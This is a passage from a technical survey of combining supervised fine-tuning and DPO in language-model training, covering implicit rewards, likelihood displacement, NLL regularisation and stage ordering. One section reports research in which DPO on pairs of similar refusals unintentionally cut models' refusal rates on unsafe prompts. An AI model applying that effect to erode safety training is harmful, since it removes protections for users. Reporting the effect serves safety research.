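Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of each side of the pair, ranking five responses per prompt by a reward model's scores. With the best response as the chosen one, AlpacaEval 2 scores on the larger set of prompts ranged only from 33.6% to 36.5% as the rejected response varied from good to worst. With the worst response as the rejected one, the score rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved. Many of the responses came from other models, so a better chosen response could teach the model something it did not already do. In self-training, the chosen response can be no better than the best of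 the model's own samples, which limits how much the model can gain from improving it.

### SFT as implicit-reward learning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT and DPO are closer relatives than their losses suggest, because SFT also learns an implicit reward. Their starting point is imitation. Let π_E be the distribution of the demonstrations, which in self-training would be the samples that pass the filter. The policy should resemble the demonstrations without straying far from the reference model:

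$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence, each defined by a convex function f. Wang and colleagues work token by token, but treating a whole response as a single action simplifies the argument.

An f-divergence can take the form of a maximisation over test functions, an identity that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, used to train image generators. If one reads the test function as a reward with its sign flipped, and swaps the order of the two optimisations, the problem turns into a search for a reward:

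$$\max_r \left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[-f^*(-r)\right] - \max_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)\right\}$$

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f. The inner maximisation is DPO's starting objective. Its maximum value is β log Z(x), and the policy that achieves it satisfies the same equation as before, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x).

Wang and colleagues then choose total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and take its conjugate to be f*(t) = t. The first term becomes the average reward of the demonstrations. After the substitution, β log Z(x) cancels and leaves

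$$\max_\pi\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first part is the SFT objective multiplied by beta. The second part contains the reference model, whose weights are frozen, so the derivative of that part is zero. On this account, SFT raises the implicit reward of the demonstrations, while DPO raises the implicit reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The reference model does affect the gradient in DPO, because it is inside the sigmoid and so changes the weight of every pair.

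The argument requires the search to begin with the best policy for the initial reward, which Wang and colleagues assume. This holds automatically if SFT starts from the reference model, because every response then has the same reward, and the best policy under a constant reward is the reference model itself. But the assumption is so easily met that it adds little. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that any policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward, as long as it gives no probability to responses that the reference model rules out. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* defines implicit rewards in the same way, for any policy. SFT and DPO therefore both search among optimal policies, but a method that changed the weights at random would also do this.

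Wang and colleagues describe the initial reward as unknown and possibly far from what users want, and say that SFT brings it into a reasonable range. As evidence, they track the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits at the first token of the response, which they interpret as the model's estimate of future reward. It rises quickly and levels off by about 150 steps. However, adding the same number to every logit changes this quantity without changing any probability, so its rise alone does not establish that the implicit reward improved.

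The choice of total variation has a more serious problem. Nowozin and colleagues list its conjugate as f*(t) = t only for t between −1/2 and 1/2, so *IQ-Learn* (2021), whose derivation Wang and colleagues follow, restricts the reward to that range. Wang and colleagues drop the limit. With it, the reference model would still constrain the policy, because rewards for the same prompt could differ by at most 1, and the log-ratios between policy and reference by at most 1/β. Training could then raise one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1, or about 2.7 at a beta of 1.

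Without the limit, the conjugate is t for every t, and the distance measure is no longer total variation. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite otherwise. The policy must then copy the demonstrations exactly, however large its KL divergence from the reference model, so the reference model cannot influence the result. This is a fair description of SFT with unlimited data and training, but the reference term disappears because the copy must be exact.

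The practical conclusion doesn't depend on this derivation, since the SFT loss contains no reference model. Wang and colleagues recommend a lower learning rate during SFT as a substitute for it, and report better models after the DPO stage that follows. They also use other divergences to derive losses that keep the reference model in the gradient. One is the Pearson χ² divergence, for which Nowozin and colleagues list no limit on t. Using it subtracts a quarter of the squared reward from each demonstration's reward, so the push on a demonstration weakens as its probability rises above the reference model's, much as a pair in DPO loses weight when its margin grows.

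## Falling probability of preferred answers and the added supervised term

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. If beta is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 5, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. These values are the same as in the earlier example, where the chosen response gained 1 and the rejected one lost 2, but here the chosen response has become about 7.4 times less likely. The loss alone does not show this drop, but a developer who also logs the chosen response's implicit reward will see that it is −0.2.

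Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while training lowers the loss. Other responses must then gain probability. This is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

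The best policy for a known reward makes low-reward responses less likely, so a chosen response should lose probability if it is only the better of two poor ones. In self-training on mathematics with an answer key, however, a correct response already has the highest possible reward, and the best policy never makes it less likely than the reference model does. Displacement in this setting therefore always moves a correct response away from its ideal probability.

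### Where the lost probability goes

The softmax is part of the explanation. When training pushes down one token, that token's logit falls and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of those other tokens gains the most. The table shows how one such step, of size 1, affects four tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
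| Before | 79% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| After pushing D down | 88.3% | 8.8% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| After pushing A down | 73.0% | 19.9% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains nine, mostly from B and C. If B continues a good answer, that answer becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and show that it is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely. But lowering the probability of the most likely token works as intended, and all the other tokens become more likely.

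Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, the rejected responses and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both all fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. They also warn that the consequences could be more serious when a model trains on its own outputs over several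 rounds.

Self-training has some protection against squeezing at the start of a round, because the policy's own samples consist mostly of likely tokens, whereas responses from people or other models often contain tokens that are unlikely under the policy. This protection weakens as DPO lowers the probability of the rejected samples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that rejected responses become very unlikely in the later stages of training, when squeezing is strongest, and attributes the late fall in the probability of chosen responses to this growing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same problem in models that handle both images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. A pair with an easy negative adds little to the loss, but its weight often remains large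 enough for the update to do damage.

Squeezing does not explain every case. If both responses are a single token, they compete at the same position. The chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls, and the two pushes cancel on every other token's logit, so the chosen token should become more probable. Yet Razin and colleagues found large falls in its probability in this setting. They fine-tuned three models to state in one token whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was benign because spelling variants such as "yes" gained probability. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", however, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

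The cause is that tokens share weights. A token's logit is the inner product of two vectors, one for the text so far (the hidden embedding) and one for the token (its unembedding). DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As a toy example, let the first coordinate stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1). Adding it to the hidden embedding changes the three logits as follows:

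| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.75 |

Training makes "No" more probable relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also makes "Yes" more probable relative to both. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" partly means moving towards agreement.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement from the hidden embeddings. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

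$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues took pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with low scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance.

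Through the same mechanism, training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The data were on-policy, so sampling from the current model does not prevent displacement. The problem was a lack of contrast between the paired responses. The refusal rate also fell when the training set contained only pairs of refusals, or only pairs of compliant answers.

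Later work has mostly refined this account. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of the displacement comes from a collapse in the probability of a few outlier tokens, rather than from an even decline across the response. With a regularisation term that accounts for these tokens, the likelihood of chosen responses stayed about the same throughout DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) surveys several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and so few good alternatives can gain the lost probability. Correct and incorrect solutions by the same model also tend to share much of their wording, so their hidden embeddings may well be similar.

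### Adding SFT to the DPO loss

A direct remedy is to reward the chosen response for its own probability as well as for its lead over the rejected one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen response divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

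Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and α (alpha) sets the strength of the new term. Pang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with a beta of 0.1 in their main experiment.

Even with an alpha of 1, the NLL term starts each round weaker than the DPO term. For a solution of 200 tokens, the NLL term's push on the chosen response's log-probability is 1/200, or 0.005, while DPO's push at the start of a round is 0.05, ten times as large. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows, but the NLL push does not depend on the margin, so the two are equal once the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05. Without the division by length, the NLL push would be 1, and training would be close to plain SFT from the start.

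Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, which they sorted into correct and incorrect using an answer key. They added the human-written solution to the correct set so that it was never empty, so the chosen responses were not purely the model's own. Ten pairs per problem gave about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round after filtering. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference. For the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to still get enough wrong answers.

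They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions the models answered correctly.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO after SFT on the chosen responses | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
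| DPO with the NLL term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |

On GSM8K, SFT on the chosen responses, which amounts to one round of STaR, gains 9.6 points, and DPO gains 6.2. The combined loss gains 17.5, more than the sum of the two. On ARC-Challenge, most of the gain comes from DPO, and the NLL term adds 2 points. On MATH, DPO alone brings no gain, and the combined loss beats SFT by only 0.9 points. The NLL term therefore helped on all three tests, but the evidence that DPO and SFT strengthen each other comes mainly from GSM8K.

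Running SFT before DPO is no substitute for including an NLL term in the loss. On GSM8K, DPO after SFT scored 60.3%, lower than DPO alone, and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell especially clearly in that run. That log-probability rose when the loss included the NLL term. Training with the combined loss scored 73.1% whether it started from the SFT model or the original one.

SFT alone has the opposite weakness. When Pang and colleagues trained only on the chosen responses, the log-probability of the rejected ones rose too and stayed close to that of the chosen ones. Any particular wrong solution shares its format, its phrasing and often most of its steps with correct ones, so SFT can raise both at the expense of the countless other texts the model might have written. This can happen even though wrong answers as a whole lose everything that correct answers gain in the ideal round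 described earlier. Ren and Sutherland saw a milder effect, in which rejected responses gained slightly early in SFT and then declined. Under the combined loss, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less so, which Pang and colleagues suggest is why it beat SFT.

To test whether later rounds helped only by supplying more data, Pang and colleagues ran a single round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, compared with 73.1% for the normal first round and 78.0% for two rounds. Doubling the data for one round of STaR raised its score only from 65.2% to 66.9%. New samples from the improved model therefore seem to help more than extra samples from the original one. However, each round was limited to 5,000 training steps, so two rounds may also have involved more training than one round with doubled data. The experiment also did not include several rounds of SFT, so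 it does not show how much of the improvement from round to round depends on DPO.

The gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of problems likely limited them. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer gave wrong answers to many questions.

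*Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same length-normalised term, also with an alpha of 1, in repeated rounds of DPO. Its small model writes hints for a larger one, and a hint counts as good if the larger model then solves the task.

### Other ways to protect the chosen response

The NLL term always pushes the chosen response up. DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) adds a push only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the method adds a term to the gap inside the DPO loss to keep the chosen response likely relative to the reference model. In the opening example, the chosen response fell by 2 and the rejected one by 5, leaving a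 gap of 3. If the penalty equals the fall in the chosen response, the gap shrinks to 1, the margin shrinks to 0.1, and the loss rises from 0.554 to 0.644. The run in which the chosen response gained 1 incurs no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.554 and is now lower than the other run's.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for adding SFT. They start with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which a beats b:

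| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy with an added SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has no probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. Half of it can go to c, the worst response, because c appears in no comparison. Adding an SFT loss on a rules this out, because that loss is lowest only when a has all the probability. The example shows only that the DPO loss permits c to gain, not that training would make this happen. If each response had its own separate logit, gradient descent would raise a and lower b, and c would not gain. Probability moves to c only when the responses share weights, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

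The general argument treats the problem as one of uncertainty. A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions, and a policy may exploit one that wrongly favours responses outside the data. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward function:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{base}})\right] - \eta\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r) \right\}$$

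The policy generates y, while y_base is drawn from a baseline distribution, such as the chosen responses in the dataset. L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, which is low when r fits the comparisons. The inner minimisation favours a reward function that fits the data but gives the policy's responses low rewards relative to the baseline's, and η (eta) sets the weight on this relative reward.

Under some conditions on the set of reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. The best policy for a given reward then has the familiar closed form, and replacing the reward with the implicit reward cancels Z(x), as in the derivation of DPO. What remains is

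$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{base}} \mid x)\right]$$

The second part is an SFT loss on the baseline responses. On this account, it guards against over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises without a matching rise in quality. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a fixed dataset and exact optimisation. They leave repeated rounds with new data to future work.

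A larger beta can't replace the SFT loss, which changes the direction of the gradient. Liu and colleagues point out that, for any one pair, beta changes only the size of DPO's gradient.

Liu and colleagues measured modest gains from adding the SFT loss. On 150 test prompts for each of two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred the version with the SFT loss to plain DPO 56% and 54% of the time. These samples are too small to distinguish either result from 50%. The clearest benefit is again in mathematics, where the GSM8K score was 49.9% with the added loss and 45.3% without it. On ARC-Challenge, the scores were 49.8% with the loss and 50.0% without it.

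Other remedies change the training data or DPO's derivation. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would be more likely when DPO began to lower their probability. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The method may help less in self-training, where the rejected responses are already fairly likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's starting objective with other divergences chosen to resist displacement.

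### When the added term is unnecessary or harmful

The case for the NLL term is weakest in open-ended writing, where many responses are equally good. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following despite displacement, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Shi and colleagues tested whether models that assign higher likelihood to chosen responses perform better. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, and used a reward model to compare their outputs with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Raising the likelihood of chosen responses did not reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. A curve fitted the relationship about 25% more closely than a straight line.

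In the same experiments, a higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one went with more varied outputs and better performance on new prompts. An NLL term can therefore overshoot if it keeps raising the likelihood of responses that are already likely enough. Too low a likelihood is also harmful. Shi and colleagues recommend watching the model's ten most likely tokens at each position. If their combined probability shrinks, or if the distribution among them becomes more concentrated while the likelihood of the chosen responses is falling, the decline has probably gone too far.

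The supervised term also trains the model to imitate whichever response is labelled as chosen. That response may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning if an answer key supplies the label, or be the less bad of two poor responses if a reward model does. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, some pairs contained two compliant answers to an unsafe prompt, so an SFT loss on the chosen one teaches the model to comply. Adding the loss still prevented the overall drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. This filtering discards most of the pairs, and keeping much more than 15% of them brought the drop back.

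Pang and colleagues trained on chosen and rejected responses that were both fairly likely under the model, and they say it is unclear whether the supervised term is necessary for responses from other sources. Liu and colleagues' results on existing preference datasets suggest that the term can still help there, though less.

A large alpha carries a further risk because it makes training resemble SFT and reduces the relative influence of the rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward push on chosen responses from its downward push on rejected ones, and finds that the upward push drives early training. The downward push matters more later, particularly for prompts unlike those in the training data, and may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

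## Running one method before the other

Pang and colleagues' combined loss applies SFT and DPO in the same training step, but most developers run them as separate stages, usually with SFT first. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) follows the standard set-up, with SFT on the chosen responses from the preference pairs, then DPO on the full pairs. The SFT checkpoint is both DPO's starting point and its frozen reference model.

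### Why SFT usually comes first

Reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can produce valid attempts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. DPO on a model's own samples has a similar problem, because each pair needs a correct and an incorrect answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight samples include both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

| Success rate | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
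|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one usable pair | 8% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 8% |

SFT that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% makes almost every such problem usable. If SFT raises it further, to 99%, most of the problems become unusable again.

SFT also provides a better reference model. The best policy for a known reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), so a style of response that the reference model almost never produces can stay rare. Suppose step-by-step solutions earn a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The multiplier for step-by-step solutions is then about 22,000. If the reference model writes them one time in a million, the best policy writes them about 2% of the time. If a little SFT first raises their probability to 1%, the best policy writes them over 99% of the time.

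In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found this kind of cold-start problem when they ran DPO directly on a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They read 50 of the model's answers to school mathematics problems. The pretrained model often gave only a final answer, even when told to reason in steps. DPO on 10,000 examples produced some step-by-step reasoning, but the model did not learn the required format and its accuracy barely improved. Using a tenth of the examples for SFT before DPO solved the problem. A lower beta also helped slightly, as the formula predicts.

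*When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) likewise reports worse results on reasoning tasks when DPO was run without SFT first. But prior SFT matters less if the model can already produce suitable answers. Pang and colleagues started from a chat model, which may be why prior SFT brought them no gain. The task also matters. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing reached 89.5% accuracy with DPO alone and 89.9% with SFT alone. The task has only two possible answers, so a preference for the right one gives the model almost the same information as training on that answer directly.

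### How SFT can hurt the DPO that follows

Wang and colleagues tested their advice to lower the SFT learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained two pretrained models with SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. The DPO settings, including a beta of 0.01, stayed the same throughout. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

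| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3% | 19.4% |

The lower rate made little difference after SFT but a larger one after DPO, especially for Mistral. The learning rate may not be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models themselves but took the higher-rate ones from an earlier public release. The benefit was not universal. When they replaced DPO with SimPO, a related method without a reference model, Mistral's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

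Wang and colleagues argue that SFT at a high learning rate moves the model too far from its pretrained state. Their results with alternative losses, which unlike ordinary SFT keep a reference model, support this. Compared with ordinary SFT, the Pearson version lowered Mistral's win rate after SFT from 6.7% to 6.2% but raised it after DPO from 21.5% to 23.1%. Llama showed the same pattern. The preference pairs came from a fixed dataset, so a lack of usable pairs can't explain the harm in these experiments. In self-training, excessive SFT could both move the model too far from its pretrained state and leave too few usable pairs.

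DPO may need only a short SFT stage. When Wang and colleagues started DPO from earlier SFT checkpoints, about 150 steps of SFT, or roughly a tenth of the conversations, gave most of the benefit. Studies of reinforcement learning have similar findings. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), extra passes through the SFT data often continued to improve scores measured right after SFT, but reduced the gains from later reinforcement learning. Scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning.

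On narrow tasks, longer SFT can help. *From SFT to RL* (2026) finds that, for models that look for security flaws in code, more passes of SFT substantially improved the DPO that followed. In the sentence-comparison experiment, DPO reached 90.05% after nine passes of SFT and 89.77% after three, a very small difference. The best learning rate also varies between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates in both stages than an established recipe for Llama 3.1 used. It is therefore safer to choose an SFT checkpoint by its results after DPO than by its score before DPO.

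### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. They did more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with 100 to 20,000 examples per task. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. Above that, the best share of preference data grew with the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

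The 1,000-example threshold is uncertain. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which studies models with up to 14 billion parameters, excludes budgets below 5,000 examples from its analysis because the results were too noisy.

These studies assume that each example serves only one stage. In self-training, a single batch of labelled samples can supply both SFT targets and DPO pairs, so the developer doesn't have to divide the samples between the stages. Reusing prompts may worsen results, though. Raghavendra and colleagues used separate prompts for the two stages because sharing them had done worse in early tests.

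The best split between training methods can change when compute is the scarce resource. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model of the split between SFT and reinforcement learning. In this model, a larger fine-tuning budget for a given pretrained model shifts the best split towards SFT, and better pretraining shifts it towards reinforcement learning.

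### Separate stages or joint training

A model can lose some of what it learned in the first stage while it trains on the second. If SFT comes second, nothing in the loss prevents this. If DPO comes second, the reference model holds the policy near the SFT checkpoint, but Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that the model still forgets, because the preference data differ from the SFT data. They analyse the problem with a weighted sum of the two losses:

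$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)$$

For some datasets, running DPO and then SFT provably leaves the weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses above its minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero, however long the stages last. The alternative is to choose at random before every step, training on preference pairs with probability λ (lambda), the weight on DPO in that sum, and on SFT examples otherwise. The expected gap then shrinks in proportion to log T/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof uses a simplified model with fixed features and shows only that such datasets exist, not that they are typical.

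Llama-3-8B was then trained on a set of human preferences and a separate set of instructions answered by GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting models' responses with those in the preference dataset, and the table shows how often it preferred the model's response.

| Training | Mostly SFT | Equal shares | Mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
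| Random choice at every step | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Loss with the larger weighted gap at each step | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

All versions scored between 72% and 76% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the versions with higher win rates did not lose knowledge. The weighted sum increased running time by up to 58%, while the two methods that switch between losses increased it only slightly. The win rates did not consistently rise with the share of DPO, so they are only a rough guide to how well each model learned the preferences.

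Joint training is most useful when the two datasets pull the model in different directions, as they may have done here. When the SFT targets are also the chosen responses, as in Pang and colleagues' loss, there is less conflict. However, Wang and colleagues report several failed attempts to train on the SFT and DPO objectives together.

### SFT after DPO

Running SFT after DPO risks more forgetting than the reverse order if SFT changes the weights more. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed every layer much more than reinforcement learning did, and suggests that this is why SFT erases what a model learned from earlier reinforcement learning. The same could happen after DPO, since Wang and colleagues list common learning rates that are 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO.

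Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, nevertheless ran SFT after DPO, with good results. They wanted to give chat models a lasting persona, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A teacher model with the constitution in its instructions wrote the chosen responses, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, answering the same prompts without the constitution. The DPO stage used a beta of 0.1 and a small NLL term.

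The model then generated the SFT data, which consisted of 10,000 responses to ten prompts about its character, such as a request for its own biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. SFT made one pass through these 12,000 transcripts at the same learning rate as DPO. Keeping the learning rate the same and training on the model's own outputs probably limited forgetting, since the steps were no larger than before and the model already tended to give such responses.

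Maiya and colleagues tested how well the persona held by having the original model write an ordinary first reply, then asking the trained model to "tell me more". A classifier predicted the persona from the second reply. Its accuracy was measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when there are no mistakes. A separate language model judged which version's responses were more coherent.

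| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence win rate of DPO and SFT over DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

DPO alone established a recognisable persona, and SFT then made the persona more consistent and the responses more coherent. Ideally, SFT on unfiltered samples from the model does not change how it responds to the prompts that produced them, so the gain probably comes from training on what the model writes about its character, which affects how it answers other prompts. Comparing DPO alone with DPO followed by SFT measures the effect of adding SFT, not the effect of the order. Simply swapping the stages would not test the order either, because the SFT transcripts depend on the persona that DPO teaches first.

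### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with automatic checks. In the DPO pairs for the reasoning models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had already completed SFT, more SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers suggest that the chosen responses were weaker than the model's earlier SFT data and no longer worth imitating, but that the model could still learn from how they differed from much worse responses. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the chosen responses mattered most, perhaps because their model still had more to learn by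 imitation.

The developers also compared combinations of stages, with one run of each:

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points after SFT and 1.4 after DPO, so DPO and reinforcement learning contributed mostly separate gains. DPO also raised pass@N on competition mathematics for N up to 32, so the model solved problems it had previously missed in 32 attempts. Elsewhere, DPO has mainly improved reliability. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for formal reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model solved 25 others, and the SFT model solved 8.

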